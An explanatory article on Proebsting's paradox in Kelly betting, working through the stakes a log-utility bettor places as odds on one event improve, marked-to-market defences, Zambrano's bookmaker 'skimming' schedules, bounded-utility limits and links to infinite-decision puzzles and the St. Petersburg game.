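# Proebsting's paradox: Kelly betting when the odds keep improving

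## The bets and the apparent contradiction

Proebsting's paradox is a puzzle about the Kelly criterion, a rule for deciding how much of one's money to stake on a favourable bet. The rule is known for being cautious, because a bettor who follows it never stakes everything on a bet he might lose, and he avoids going broke over a long run of good bets. The computer scientist Todd Proebsting noticed that the rule gives strange results when the odds on a single event improve after the first bet is placed. The bettor adds to his stake at each better offer, and if the offers keep coming, he ends up with nearly all his money on one outcome. Proebsting emailed the problem to the mathematician and hedge fund manager Edward O. Thorp.

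Thorp published the exchange in September 2008 in Wilmott Magazine, which is for people in quantitative finance. By then the Kelly criterion had spread well beyond casinos. In *Understanding the Kelly Criterion*, a reprint of his account, Thorp (2011) recalls his son reporting from a value investors' conference in May 2007 that "everyone" there said they were using it.

### Kelly's rule for a single bet

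At odds of b to 1, a bettor who stakes $1 gains $b if he wins and loses his $1 if he doesn't. Suppose he thinks an event has a 50% chance of happening and is offered odds of 2 to 1. Each dollar he stakes is equally likely to gain two dollars or lose one, so it earns 50 cents on average. If he cares only about his average final wealth, he should therefore stake everything. But he then has an even chance of losing it all, and if he keeps betting this way, he is almost sure to go broke.

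Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, met the same difficulty with a gambler who gets advance word of results over an unreliable wire. Betting all his capital each time would maximise the gambler's expected capital, but if he went on indefinitely, he would go broke with probability one. Kelly had him maximise the expected logarithm of his capital because repeated bets multiply wealth and logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so the law of large numbers applies to the sum. He insisted that this choice had nothing to do with how much the gambler valued his money. He granted, however, that for a gambler who stops after a fixed number of bets, the right stake depends on how the gambler weighs being broke against having a fortune.

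Daniel Bernoulli had already used the logarithm in the eighteenth century to measure what money is worth to its owner, as Thorp (2006) recounts in *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack Sports Betting, and the Stock Market*. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) states the modern rule as maximising the expected log of your "bank multiplier", the number by which the bet multiplies your bankroll.

For a 50/50 event the rule reduces to a short formula. Set the bettor's wealth at 1 and let f be the share he stakes at odds of b to 1. If he loses he has 1 − f, and if he wins he has 1 + bf, so the expected logarithm of his final wealth is

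½ ln(1 − f) + ½ ln(1 + bf).

Staking a little more raises the second term and lowers the first. The two effects balance where b/(1 + bf) = 1/(1 − f). Multiplying out gives b − bf = 1 + bf, and therefore

f = (b − 1)/(2b).

The formula gives a stake of zero at even money, 25% of the bettor's wealth at 2 to 1, and 40% at 5 to 1. Because (b − 1)/(2b) equals ½ − 1/(2b), a single stake is always less than half of his wealth, whatever the odds. This limit is the probability of winning. For an event with probability p of success and q = 1 − p of failure, Thorp gives the general formula f = (bp − q)/b, which equals p − q/b. A Kelly bettor making one bet therefore stakes a smaller share of his wealth than the probability he assigns to winning, unless he is certain to win.

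### A better offer on the same event

Proebsting asked Thorp about a bettor who has used the Kelly criterion to stake 25% of his capital at 2 to 1 on an event he thinks has a 50% chance of happening. Before the event is decided, someone offers him 5 to 1 on it. His estimate of the chance hasn't changed, and he has to decide how much to add. A natural guess is 15% of his original capital, which would bring his total stake to the 40% he would have bet if he had been offered 5 to 1 first.

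The criterion tells him to add more than that. With the first bet in place, he will have 0.75 if the event goes against him and 1.5 if it goes his way. An additional stake f at 5 to 1 turns these into 0.75 − f and 1.5 + 5f, so he now has to maximise

½ ln(0.75 − f) + ½ ln(1.5 + 5f).

The balance condition is 5/(1.5 + 5f) = 1/(0.75 − f). Multiplying out gives 3.75 − 5f = 1.5 + 5f, so 10f = 2.25 and f = 0.225. His total stake, the share of his original wealth he loses if the event goes against him, is 25% + 22.5% = 47.5%.

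So a bettor who got 2 to 1 on part of his stake risks more than one who got 5 to 1 on all of it. The first bettor's average odds, weighted by the size of his two bets, are about 3.4 to 1, and a Kelly bettor offered those odds at the outset would have staked only about 35% of his wealth. The bettor who made both bets also ends up worse off whether he wins or loses, with 2.625 or 0.525 times his original wealth, against 3 or 0.6 times for the bettor who waited.

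The same calculation yields a general formula for a bettor who already holds a position on a 50/50 event and is then offered 5 to 1:

f = (4 − u − 5d)/10.

Here u is the gain from the existing position if the event happens, and d is the loss if it does not, both as shares of original wealth. The formula comes from maximising ½ ln(1 − d − f) + ½ ln(1 + u + 5f). A bettor with no position has u = d = 0 and stakes 40%, as before. A bettor who has already staked 40% at 5 to 1 has u = 2 and d = 0.4, and adds nothing. Proebsting's bettor has u = 0.5 and d = 0.25, so the additional stake is 2.25/10, or 22.5%.

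The formula also shows where the extra 7.5% comes from. If the bettor had placed his first 25% at 5 to 1, d would still be 0.25 but u would be 1.25, and he would add 15% to reach the expected 40%. Because he placed it at 2 to 1, u is only 0.5. His possible winnings from the first bet are 0.75 lower, and the formula divides this difference by 10, so he bets an additional 7.5% of his wealth.

Nor is the effect peculiar to these odds. Zambrano (2014), in *Subtle price discrimination and surplus extraction under uncertainty*, works out the total for any pair of offers on a 50/50 event. Write b₁ and b₂ for the first and second odds, and f₁ and f₂ for what a Kelly bettor would stake at each if it were the only offer. The total stake is then

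f₂ + f₁(b₂ − b₁)/(2b₂).

The second term is positive whenever the odds have improved on an already favourable bet.

### Odds that keep doubling

A string bet is a series of bets on one event, offered at changing odds before the event is decided. Zambrano reports that Thorp extended Proebsting's problem to a string in which the odds on a 50/50 event start at 2 to 1 and double with each new bet. As the string gets longer, the total stake approaches the whole bankroll.

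The stakes come out as 1/4, 3/16, 9/64 and so on, each three quarters of the one before. After n offers the bettor has (3/4)^n of his original wealth if he loses and (3/2)^n times it if he wins. The proof is by induction. Before any offer, n is zero and both amounts are 1, as they should be. Suppose that the claim holds after n offers. The next odds are b = 2^(n+1), and the bettor chooses f to maximise

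½ ln((3/4)^n − f) + ½ ln((3/2)^n + bf).

Setting the derivative to zero gives

f = ½(3/4)^n − (3/2)^n/(2b).

Since b is 2^(n+1), the last term equals ¼(3/4)^n, so f = ¼(3/4)^n, which is a quarter of the bettor's remaining cash. If he loses, he keeps the other three quarters, or (3/4)^(n+1). If he wins, the new bet adds bf = ½(3/2)^n to the (3/2)^n he would already have had, for a total of (3/2)^(n+1). The claim therefore holds after n + 1 offers too, and so for every n.

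For a bettor who starts with a bankroll of 1, the string runs as follows.

| Offer | Odds | New stake | Total stake | Wealth after a loss | Wealth after a win |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 25.0% | 25.0% | 0.750 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 4 to 1 | 18.8% | 43.8% | 0.563 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 8 to 1 | 14.1% | 57.8% | 0.422 | 3.38 |
| 4 | 16 to 1 | 10.5% | 68.4% | 0.316 | 5.06 |
| 5 | 32 to 1 | 7.9% | 76.3% | 0.237 | 7.59 |
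| 10 | 1,024 to 1 | 1.9% | 94.4% | 0.056 | 57.67 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 to 1 | 0.1% | 99.7% | 0.003 | 3,325.26 |

By the third offer, the bettor has staked more than 50% of his money, although a single Kelly bet on this event would always be less than that, whatever the odds. After the tenth, he has staked 94.4%. If the tenth offer, at 1,024 to 1, had been the only one, he would have staked just under half.

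Doubling the odds keeps the arithmetic simple, but any rise in the odds leads a Kelly bettor who has already bet to stake more. He adds a share of his remaining cash equal to half of one minus the ratio of the old odds to the new. This is a quarter of his cash each time the odds double and a third each time they triple. In Proebsting's example the ratio is 2/5, so the bettor adds 30% of his remaining 75%, which is again 22.5%.

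As the string of offers continues, the odds and the bettor's possible winnings grow without limit. The total stake after n offers is 1 − (3/4)^n of the bettor's wealth, which approaches 100% but stays below it for any finite n. Kelly betting maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth, and ln 0 is minus infinity, so no prize can make up for even a small chance of ending with nothing. Zambrano's statement that the Kelly bettor would eventually bet his entire wealth, with a 50% risk of complete ruin, is true only in the limit of an infinite string of offers.

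### The no-ruin property

Even with that correction, the result seems to conflict with the Kelly criterion's reputation for avoiding ruin. Thorp distinguishes two meanings of ruin. In the strict sense, a bettor is ruined when his wealth reaches zero. This cannot happen if he always stakes a fixed fraction below 100% of his wealth and money is infinitely divisible. In the other sense, a bettor is ruined if his wealth never reaches zero but becomes almost certain to fall below any given positive amount as the bets continue.

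Ruin in this looser sense is a real danger for people who bet too much on good bets. Thorp's example is an even-money bet on a coin toss that the bettor wins 53% of the time. The Kelly stake is 6% of current wealth on each toss. A bettor who stakes that much will, with probability one, see his fortune eventually pass any fixed sum and stay above it. Staking less has the same result, but more slowly. Anyone who regularly stakes more than a threshold just below 12% sees his wealth dwindle towards zero, although every toss is in his favour. The Kelly stake is always below the threshold, but a bettor who overestimates his advantage may stake more than the threshold, which is one reason why, as *Who has the best probabilities?* notes, many stake only a fixed fraction of the Kelly amount.

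According to Zambrano, a Kelly bettor can never be ruined, either absolutely (his capital equals zero) or asymptotically (his capital tends to zero with positive probability). The doubling string is consistent with the claim about absolute ruin, since the bettor always keeps some cash, but it seems to contradict the claim about asymptotic ruin. As the offers continue, the wealth he would have after a loss shrinks towards zero, while the probability of that loss stays at 50%. This happens even though every bet is favourable by his own estimate and sized by the Kelly formula. However, the theorem that rules out ruin concerns a long run of independent bets, and all of his bets depend on a single event.

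## The view that the Kelly bettor is right

Thorp based his reply to Proebsting on this need for independent bets, which applies to both the Kelly criterion's growth results and its protection from ruin. Both still hold if the dependence between bets is limited.

To see how much independence matters, suppose a Kelly bettor takes ten separate 50/50 bets at 2 to 1, staking 25% of his current wealth each time. Each win multiplies his wealth by 1.5 and each loss multiplies it by 0.75. If he wins all ten, he has exactly as much as if he had won after ten offers in the doubling string, and the same holds if he loses all ten. The expected log growth per bet is also the same, ½ ln(9/8), or about 0.059.

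A bettor who makes ten separate bets has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of losing them all. He finishes behind if he wins four or fewer, and the chance of that is about 38%. Over 100 such bets, his chance of finishing behind falls to about 4%. For the bettor in the doubling string, it stays at 50% however many offers he takes.

The growth result doesn't require returns to be independent. Lam (2025), in *Beating the Best Constant Rebalancing Portfolio in Long-Term Investment*, describes the classical Kelly criterion as valid only when returns are independent and identically distributed, and extends it to markets with recurring patterns, such as day-of-the-week effects. Algoet and Cover (1988), in *Asymptotic Optimality and Asymptotic Equipartition Properties of Log-Optimum Investment*, had already proved a more general result for an investor who maximises the expected log return of each period,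 given what he knows at the time. No other strategy can keep pulling ahead of him at an exponential rate, however the periods depend on one another.

However, this investor collects the result of one period before he divides his capital for the next. Proebsting's bettor has to decide on a second bet while his first 25% is still tied up, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to him. Thorp's reply therefore removes the contradiction with the theorems but doesn't settle whether adding 22.5% is a good idea.

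### What the first bet is worth at 5 to 1

Zambrano reports that Aaron Brown, a finance author, defended the bettor more directly in a message to Thorp. Brown argued that the bettor is poorer by the time he makes his second bet, because the better offer has lowered the value of the bet he already holds.

The bettor's first bet cost 0.25 of his original wealth and will pay back 0.75 if he wins, counting the returned stake. At 5 to 1, each dollar on a winning bet pays back six, so a bet with the same payoff now costs 0.125. He therefore has 0.75 in cash and a bet worth 0.125. His marked-to-market wealth, meaning his cash plus what his bets would fetch at the current odds, is 0.875.

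A Kelly bettor with 0.875 in cash would stake 40% of it at 5 to 1, which is 0.35. He would have 0.525 after a loss and 0.875 + 5 × 0.35 = 2.625 after a win. The original calculation, in which he kept the first bet and added 22.5%, gave the same two figures. He doesn't have to sell the first bet, because it is worth 0.125 at the new odds and adding 0.225 brings it to 0.35.

Noon (2014), in *Extending Kelly Staking Strategies to Peer-to-Peer Betting Exchanges*, calls this a satisfying solution and shows that the two methods agree for any probability p and any improvement in the odds from b₁ to b₂. The additional stake, as a share of original wealth, is

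p(1 − p)(1 + b₁)(b₂ − b₁)/(b₁b₂).

With p = ½ and odds of 2 and then 5 to 1, this is 0.25 × 3 × 3/10, or 0.225.

Beuoy (2026), in *Kelly Betting as Bayesian Model Evaluation*, reaches the same rule from a different problem, how to score forecasts that change during a game. He has the forecasters bet against each other and finds that a Kelly bettor with existing bets should bet in proportion to his marked-to-market bankroll. In his example, two forecasters start with $50 each. After one quarter of a basketball game, one has cut his estimate of the home team's chances from 80% to 50%, and his holdings are down to $45, although nobody has won anything yet.

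Proebsting's bettor loses buying power when the odds improve. He might object that he hasn't lost anything either. He still thinks the event has a 50% chance, so by his own estimate the first bet will still pay back 0.375 on average, and he is free to ignore the new offer. Both points are true, but someone who still had all his cash when the 5 to 1 offer arrived could expect log growth of 0.294. The bettor has only 0.875 to use at those odds, so his expected log growth is 0.294 + ln 0.875, or 0.160.

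Brown's account also makes the long string look less reckless. When the tenth offer arrives, at 1,024 to 1, the bettor's marked-to-market wealth is down to 11.3% of his starting wealth. After betting, he has just under half of that on the event, as a single Kelly bet would require. He has staked 94.4% of his starting wealth in total, but almost 89 percentage points of that were lost as his earlier bets fell in value, and his position is worth less than 6 percentage points at the current odds.

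Noon thinks the problem matters less on a betting exchange, where customers bet against one another, because exchanges limit the odds. But a limit on the odds does not give much protection by itself. Betfair's maximum is 1,000, counting the returned stake, which leaves room for nine offers in the doubling string, and by the ninth the total stake is 92.5% of the bankroll.

### Why a poorer bettor has more at stake

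Zambrano accepts Brown's argument but points out that it is incomplete. A loss on paper could just as well have led the bettor to bet less, so the increase in his total stake still needs an explanation.

Zambrano argues from the odds on the next dollar. The bettor's average odds are worse than 5 to 1, but he can't change the terms of the bet he has already made. Each additional dollar he stakes will either lose one dollar or win five, just as it would if he had waited. The only difference between him and the bettor who waited is that he has less wealth.

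A bettor who maximises the expected logarithm responds to a fall in wealth by reducing both of his possible outcomes in proportion. At 5 to 1 on a 50/50 event, he always keeps 60% of his wealth in cash. The bettor who waited keeps 0.6, and the one whose wealth has fallen to 0.875 keeps 0.525. Measured at the current odds, the second bettor has in fact bet less, 0.35 against 0.40. His total stake is higher because it counts everything he stands to lose from his original wealth, including the 0.125 that has already gone:

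0.875 × 40% + 0.125 × 100% = 47.5%.

He could keep 0.6 in cash. That would leave 0.275 of his marked-to-market wealth in the bet, and he would have 2.25 after a win. A small additional stake would raise the logarithm of his wealth at a rate of 5/2.25, or 2.22, if he wins, and lower it at a rate of 1/0.6, or 1.67, if he loses. The two outcomes are equally likely, so he should stake more until his cash falls to 0.525, where both rates are about 1.90.

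### Topping up to 40%

An editor on Wikipedia's *Talk:Proebsting's paradox* argued in 2014 that there is no paradox, because the bettor should use the latest odds and add only 15% of his original wealth. This would leave him with 60% of that wealth in cash. The expected log growth of each choice is half the logarithm of the product of his wealth after a win and his wealth after a loss.

| Choice | Wealth after a loss | Wealth after a win | Expected log growth |
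|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Make only the first bet | 0.750 | 1.500 | 0.059 |
| Top up to 40% | 0.600 | 2.250 | 0.150 |
| Add 22.5% | 0.525 | 2.625 | 0.160 |
| Wait for 5 to 1 and stake 40% | 0.600 | 3.000 | 0.294 |

Adding 22.5% gives slightly higher expected log growth than topping up. By that measure, it is worth as much as having 1.174 times the bettor's original wealth for certain, compared with 1.162 times for topping up. A bettor could reasonably give up the difference to have 7.5% less of his wealth at risk, but he would then be pursuing a different goal from that of the Kelly criterion, under which the right amount to add is still 22.5%.

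Traders had a similar dispute when Ulrich (2011), in *Proebsting's paradox*, asked an online group whether the problem affected their rule for sizing positions. Ralph Vince, who writes on the subject, called it a "faux" paradox. He insisted that the best fraction to bet on a fair coin can never exceed 50%, whatever the payout, and blamed the apparent paradox on a confusion between fractions and leverage factors, which can be greater than one. That distinction matters for investments that can lose only part of their value, but here a losing bet loses the whole stake, so the two numbers are the same.

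Vince's 50% limit is correct for a bettor who has only cash. It is also correct each time he adds to his bet at better odds, if one measures his position against his marked-to-market wealth. His total stake exceeds 50% only as a share of the larger sum he started with.

In a later post Vince asked what kind of bets Proebsting had in mind. For two bets in sequence, he gave stakes of 25% and 40%. For two simultaneous bets, he gave 17.9% and 38.7%, which are the right figures for two independent coin tosses. For a single bet whose odds change before the result, he advised amending the bet to the new odds, which again means 40%.

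This last answer would be right if the bettor could cancel his first bet for free, or if the bookmaker agreed to pay the new odds on the old stake. Cancelling would bring his wealth back to 1, and he would stake 40% of it at 5 to 1. In Proebsting's problem, however, the first 25% stays at 2 to 1. Getting out of that bet at the current odds would cost him 0.125. If he then staked 40% of what remained, he would end up with the same amounts as before, 2.625 if he won and 0.525 if he lost.

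### Whether the first bet was too large

Another editor on Wikipedia's talk page pointed out in 2010 that the expected logarithm of wealth rises with every offer in the doubling string, so the bettor can stop at any time and be glad he bet. After ten offers it has risen by 0.59, but a bettor who took only the tenth would have expected log growth of 2.77. The later bets are sensible given the earlier ones, so any mistake was in betting so much so early.

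Whether the first bet was a mistake depends on what the bettor expected. The standard formula for that bet assumes that he will have no further chance to bet before the result. Suppose instead he thinks that an offer of 5 to 1 will follow the offer of 2 to 1 with probability q, and that his estimate of the event's probability will stay at 50%. He has to choose his first stake, f.

If no second offer comes, his expected log growth is ½ ln(1 + 2f) + ½ ln(1 − f). If it does come, he will have 1 − f in cash and a bet that pays back 3f after a win. At 5 to 1 this bet is worth 3f/6, or f/2, so his marked-to-market wealth is 1 − f/2. He then makes the best use of the new odds, which adds 0.294 whatever f was. Since that constant doesn't affect the choice, he should maximise

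(1 − q)[½ ln(1 + 2f) + ½ ln(1 − f)] + q ln(1 − f/2).

Setting the derivative to zero gives

(1 − q)(1 − 4f)/[2(1 + 2f)(1 − f)] = q/(2 − f),

and multiplying out gives

4f² − (9 − 7q)f + 2 − 4q = 0.

The stake f is the smaller root. With q = 0 the equation is 4f² − 9f + 2 = 0, and f is 25%, the ordinary Kelly bet. With q = 0.25 it becomes 16f² − 29f + 4 = 0, so f = (29 − √585)/32, or about 15%. With q = 0.5 the constant term is zero, and so is f. If the second offer arrives, the bettor adds 0.4 − 0.7f, for a total stake of 0.4 + 0.3f.

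| Chance of a later 5 to 1 offer | First stake | Total stake if the offer comes |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 25.0% | 47.5% |
| 10% | 21.5% | 46.5% |
| 25% | 15.0% | 44.5% |
| 40% | 6.7% | 42.0% |
| 50% | 0.0% | 40.0% |

A small first bet earns 50 cents per dollar on average if no better offer comes, and it loses half its value if one does. The cut-off is 50% because betting early gains nothing when the two cases are equally likely.

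The table also shows that a total stake above 40% does not prove the bettor made a mistake. A bettor who allowed for a 25% chance of better odds, and then got them, would still end up with 44.5% at stake. He made a reasonable first bet, the odds then moved against that bet, and he responded correctly to being poorer.

Treating the first bet this way also brings the string closer to Algoet and Cover's setting. If the bettor can buy and sell bets at the current odds, a period ends whenever the odds change, and the return on his bet is the change in its price. Their rule requires him to consider how that price is likely to move. If he knew that the odds would double nine times, he would not bet until the last offer.

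The ordinary Kelly bet does quite well when better odds are unlikely to follow, but badly when they are likely. With a 25% chance of a later 5 to 1 offer, the usual first stake of 25% of the bankroll gives expected log growth of 0.084, compared with 0.091 for the best first stake and 0.073 for not betting until 5 to 1 appears. With a 50% chance, the usual stake gives 0.110 and waiting gives 0.147.

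Noon makes a similar comparison for a fair coin, with odds of 1.05 to 1 that may improve to 1.10 to 1. He concludes that the bettor should skip the first bet if the chance of improvement is above 34.4%. But he compares only the full Kelly stake with no stake. If the bettor can make a smaller first bet, the method used above gives a cut-off of about 51%.

Expecting the odds to change can also be a reason to bet more. On an exchange, the bettor can take the other side of his own bet. In Noon's example, if the odds on the coin fall from 1.05 to 1 to even money, he can lock in a profit of about 0.06% of his wealth whichever way the coin lands. That gives him twice the log growth of leaving the bet alone. A bettor who was sure of such a fall might initially stake more than the Kelly amount, because he would plan to close the bet before the result.

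Noon also analyzes a case in which the bettor's information changes. A referee picks either a fair coin or one that lands tails 52% of the time, and the bettor has a one in four chance of finding out which it is before the toss. The best plan is to stake about 0.7% of his wealth on tails at first and raise this to about 3% if he learns that the coin is biased. Betting by the Kelly formula at each stage, ignoring what he might learn later, achieves about 95% of the best plan's growth rate. Waiting to bet until he is certain achieves only 72%.

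Noon connects this with the economist Paul Samuelson's criticism that an investor who maximises expected log wealth doesn't know what opportunity will come next. Noon suggests that exchanges with enough trading could remove the difficulty, because the bettor could reduce old bets to pay for new ones. This would help a bettor whose money was tied up elsewhere when a good offer came along. It wouldn't help Proebsting's bettor recover his 0.125, since he could sell only at the new odds. He can guard against that loss only through the size of his first bet, which requires an estimate of q. The calculation above also assumes that q doesn't depend on his stake, which may be false if a bookmaker chooses the order of the offers.

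## The view that a bookmaker can exploit the bettor

A bookmaker who knows that her customer follows the Kelly criterion can work out how much he will stake at any odds and choose the order of her offers accordingly. Zambrano argues that this is how string bets work. He compares them to price discrimination, in which a seller charges different prices for the same good to collect more of what it is worth to the buyer. One of his examples is a shop that steeply discounts certain items only for customers who first commit to buying some at the regular price.

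The odds set the price of a bet. At even money, a bettor risks $1 for each dollar he could win, while at 100 to 1 he risks only a cent. His first small bet is worth the most to him. With no position on a 50/50 event, he gains from a small bet at any odds better than evens. If he already stands to have half his wealth after a loss and twice his wealth after a win, he will add to the bet only at odds better than 4 to 1. A bookmaker who opens at 100 to 1 gives him those odds on every dollar, although he would have accepted much worse odds on most of them. If she starts just above evens and raises the odds gradually, she sells him each part of the bet at close to the worst odds he will take.

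### Raising the odds in small steps

If the odds on a 50/50 event rise very slightly, from b to b + db, the earlier formula for the added stake comes to db/(2b) of a Kelly bettor's remaining cash. The logarithm of his cash therefore falls half as fast as the logarithm of the odds rises. If the odds start at evens and rise continuously to b, he has

b^(−1/2) after a loss and b^(1/2) after a win.

The second amount follows because a Kelly bettor on a 50/50 event always bets so that he has b times as much after a win as after a loss. The two amounts multiply to 1, so his expected log growth is zero, however high the odds go.

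At 100 to 1, he has staked 90% of his wealth and will end up with either a tenth of it or ten times it. If 100 to 1 had been the first offer, he would have staked 49.5%. The table shows the cases between these extremes, in which the bookmaker reaches 100 to 1 through a series of offers that each multiply the odds by the same factor. With two offers, for instance, the odds are 10 to 1 and then 100 to 1.

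| Offers | Total stake | Wealth after a loss | Wealth after a win | Expected log growth |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 49.5% | 0.505 | 50.5 | 1.62 |
| 2 | 69.8% | 0.303 | 30.3 | 1.11 |
| 4 | 81.2% | 0.188 | 18.8 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 87.0% | 0.130 | 13.0 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 89.7% | 0.103 | 10.3 | 0.03 |
| Continuous rise | 90.0% | 0.100 | 10.0 | 0.00 |

This works only if the bettor doesn't see the better odds coming. If he did, he would wait for them.

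### A schedule the bettor can see in advance

Zambrano's main result does not depend on the bookmaker surprising the bettor. He considers a "structured bet", in which the bookmaker announces in advance how much she will pay on a winning stake of each size. The bettor can get the best odds only on money he adds after staking a large amount at worse odds. Zambrano calls this skimming, because it leaves the bettor almost none of the benefit of betting.

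His Theorem 3 concerns a Kelly bettor who thinks an event has a 50% chance. According to the theorem, for any total stake between 50% and 100% of the bettor's wealth and any small positive expected log growth, some schedule will lead the bettor to choose exactly that stake and leave him with exactly that growth.

Suppose the bookmaker wants the bettor to stake 90% of his wealth for an expected log growth of 0.01. For any fraction f of his wealth up to 88.6%, she pays a profit of f/(1 − f) if he wins. He would have 1 − f after a loss and 1/(1 − f) after a win, so his expected log growth is zero at every stake in this range and he is indifferent between them. He would get the same terms, bit by bit, if the odds rose continuously from evens.

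Once he has staked 88.6% of his wealth, the schedule pays about 102 to 1. He stakes another 1.4% at those odds and stops at 90%, which leaves him with 0.1 times his starting wealth if he loses and 10.2 times if he wins. His expected log growth is ½ ln(0.1 × 10.202), or 0.01, equivalent to a certain gain of 1%. If he could have placed his whole bet at 102 to 1, he would have staked 49.5% of his wealth, for expected log growth of 1.63.

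Knowing the whole schedule doesn't help the bettor, since he can't skip to the last part. His only alternative is not to bet, which gives zero growth, so under the Kelly criterion he should accept.

Zambrano traces the result to the maxim "Good odds are worth paying for". The bookmaker could achieve much the same thing by charging an entry fee. The right to bet freely at 100 to 1 is worth as much to a Kelly bettor as multiplying his wealth by 5.05, so he would pay up to 80.2% of his wealth for it. He would then stake 49.5% of what remained, ending with a tenth of his original wealth if he lost or ten times it if he won, as in the continuous string.

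### What the bookmaker gains

Skimming removes the bettor's expected log growth but not necessarily his money. If the event really has a 50% chance, he has on average 5.05 times his original wealth after the continuous string of odds up to 100 to 1, so the bookmaker loses an average of 4.05 times that original wealth. She would have lost an average of 24.5 times it by opening at 100 to 1, and nothing by not taking bets.

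The bookmaker makes money on average only if the chance of the event is below 1 in 11. If she had opened at 100 to 1, the chance would have to be below 1 in 101. A string of offers therefore gives her a much larger margin for error when the bettor is overconfident, but it does not let her profit on average from a bettor whose estimate is right.

If she can bet on the event elsewhere at 100 to 1, however, she can stake 9.8% of the bettor's original wealth there and secure a profit of 80.2% of that wealth whether or not the event happens. Her profit exactly equals the fall in his marked-to-market wealth, which is the loss that Aaron Brown identified. She makes it by buying the bet at a lower price than she sold it to him. A bettor who could use the same market would have no reason to bet with her.

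### Bettors who do not maximise growth

Economists such as Paul Samuelson and Robert Merton objected that an investor should follow his own attitude to risk, even when it conflicts with the Kelly criterion. Zambrano replies that they cannot cite skimming as an argument against Kelly betting, because the rules they would replace it with are also vulnerable to skimming.

He considers bettors who maximise expected utility, where utility is a smooth, increasing function of wealth and each extra dollar adds less than the one before. He shows that any such bettor who bets at 2 to 1 and is then offered 5 to 1 ends up with a larger total stake than if 5 to 1 had come first. As with the Kelly bettor, the better odds make the bettor poorer, and a poorer bettor keeps less in cash.

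Theorem 4 extends skimming to these bettors, with their benefit measured by the certainty equivalent, the sure amount of wealth that a bettor likes as much as his gamble. According to the theorem, for any stake r smaller than the bettor's wealth W, a bookmaker can design a schedule that leads the bettor to stake r and leaves his certainty equivalent only slightly above W.

The proof requires a prize I large enough to make up for an even chance of losing r:

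½u(W − r) + ½u(W + I) = u(W).

For some bettors, no such prize exists. Suppose a bettor has wealth W = 1 and utility u(w) = −1/w, which meets all of Zambrano's stated assumptions. Losing half his wealth lowers his utility by 1, from −1 to −2. Since his utility can never reach zero, no prize can raise it by as much as 1. He will therefore refuse any even-chance gamble that could cost him half his wealth or more, whatever it pays. Theorem 4, whose proof assumes that the prize exists, fails for him at those stakes.

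The same comparison gives a general condition. At 50/50, a prize has to raise utility by at least as much as the loss would lower it. Let M be the ceiling on utility, the level that no amount of wealth can take it past. With wealth set at 1, the bettor will never risk everything if

u(1) − u(0) > M − u(1).

Replacing u(0) with u(1 − r) gives the condition for refusing to risk r. This condition covers string bets as well as schedules, because the bettor accepts each offer only if it raises his expected utility, so his total position must be at least as good for him as not betting.

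This condition gives a maximum total stake of 75% for a bettor with utility −1/√w, 50% for −1/w and 29% for −1/w². All three are more cautious than a Kelly bettor, whose logarithmic utility has no upper limit. Skimming still works on them up to these maximum stakes. If the odds rise continuously from evens to 100 to 1, the bettor with utility −1/w stakes 45% of his wealth, compared with 8% if 100 to 1 is the first offer.

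A ceiling on utility protects the bettor only if it is low enough. If his utility is logarithmic up to 1,000 times his present wealth and flat beyond that, a bookmaker could still get him to stake 99.9% of his wealth. The bookmaker's limited funds can also limit the stake. A Kelly bettor will stake 99% of his wealth on an even chance only if a win would leave him with at least 100 times that wealth, so a bookmaker who can't credibly promise that much can't get him to stake 99%.

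Theorem 4 holds at every level of wealth only if utility is unbounded above. If utility has a ceiling, a rich enough bettor is so close to it that no prize could make up for an even chance of losing nearly everything. Zambrano's defence of the Kelly criterion is therefore too broad. Many of the rules that the criterion's critics would accept do allow skimming, but some of them limit the damage in a way that the Kelly criterion doesn't.

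### If the offers never stop

When the odds double each time, the steps are large enough that a Kelly bettor gains from every offer. Each one adds the same 0.059 to his expected log growth, so he would always do better to take one more. But if he could take all of them, he would have an even chance of ending with nothing. His expected log growth would then be undefined, because it would be half of minus infinity plus half of plus infinity.

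If the odds rose continuously without end, the bettor would face the same two final outcomes, even though his expected log growth would have been zero at every finite stage. The value at each finite stage therefore doesn't determine the value of the completed sequence.

In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) describe a similar trap that doesn't involve chance. A man in Purgatory agrees to spend a day in Hell in return for two later days in Heaven. At the end of each day in Hell he gets the same offer and accepts it, so he never leaves. They argue that the ability to commit in advance can prevent losses of this kind. A Kelly bettor could commit to stopping after ten offers, but stopping after eleven would rank higher by the Kelly criterion.

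They regard an upper bound on utility as a last resort. Ord (2025), in *Evaluating the Infinite*, also resists one and proposes giving infinite sums more precise values instead. He uses the hyperreal numbers, which extend the ordinary numbers to include infinite and infinitely small ones. The sum 1 + 1 + 1 + ... then has the infinite value ω, and 2 + 2 + 2 + ... has 2ω.

By this method, the doubling string has expected log growth of about 0.059ω, while the continuous rise has zero. The bettor's cash after a loss is (3/4)^ω of his original wealth, which is infinitely small but not zero. The method lets him compare the two sequences, but it also implies that an even chance of keeping almost nothing is infinitely good. The difficulty also arises with finitely many offers, since ten are enough to put nearly all his money at stake.

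### The St. Petersburg game

Expected values that grow without limit have troubled decision theorists since 1713, when Nicolaus Bernoulli described what became the St. Petersburg game. In the usual version, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads and pays the player $2 if that takes one toss, $4 if it takes two, $8 if it takes three and so on. Each possible result adds $1 to the expected payment, which is therefore infinite, though hardly anyone would pay much to play.

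Daniel Bernoulli's logarithmic utility solves this version, because doubling the prize adds only a fixed amount of utility. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *The St. Petersburg Paradox* explains, Karl Menger showed in 1934 that larger prizes bring the problem back. In his game, a free ticket would multiply the player's wealth by e² (about 7.4) if heads first came on the first toss, e⁴ (about 55) on the second, e⁸ (about 2,981) on the third, and so on. Each further toss doubles the gain in log wealth, so the expected gain is infinite.

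Peters (2011), in *Menger 1934 revisited*, objects that Menger left the ticket price out of his calculation. A player who maximises expected log wealth will refuse any price that could leave him with nothing. In Menger's game, such prices start at e² (about 7.4) times his wealth. He would have to borrow to pay anything close to this, but even the smallest prize would cover the loan.

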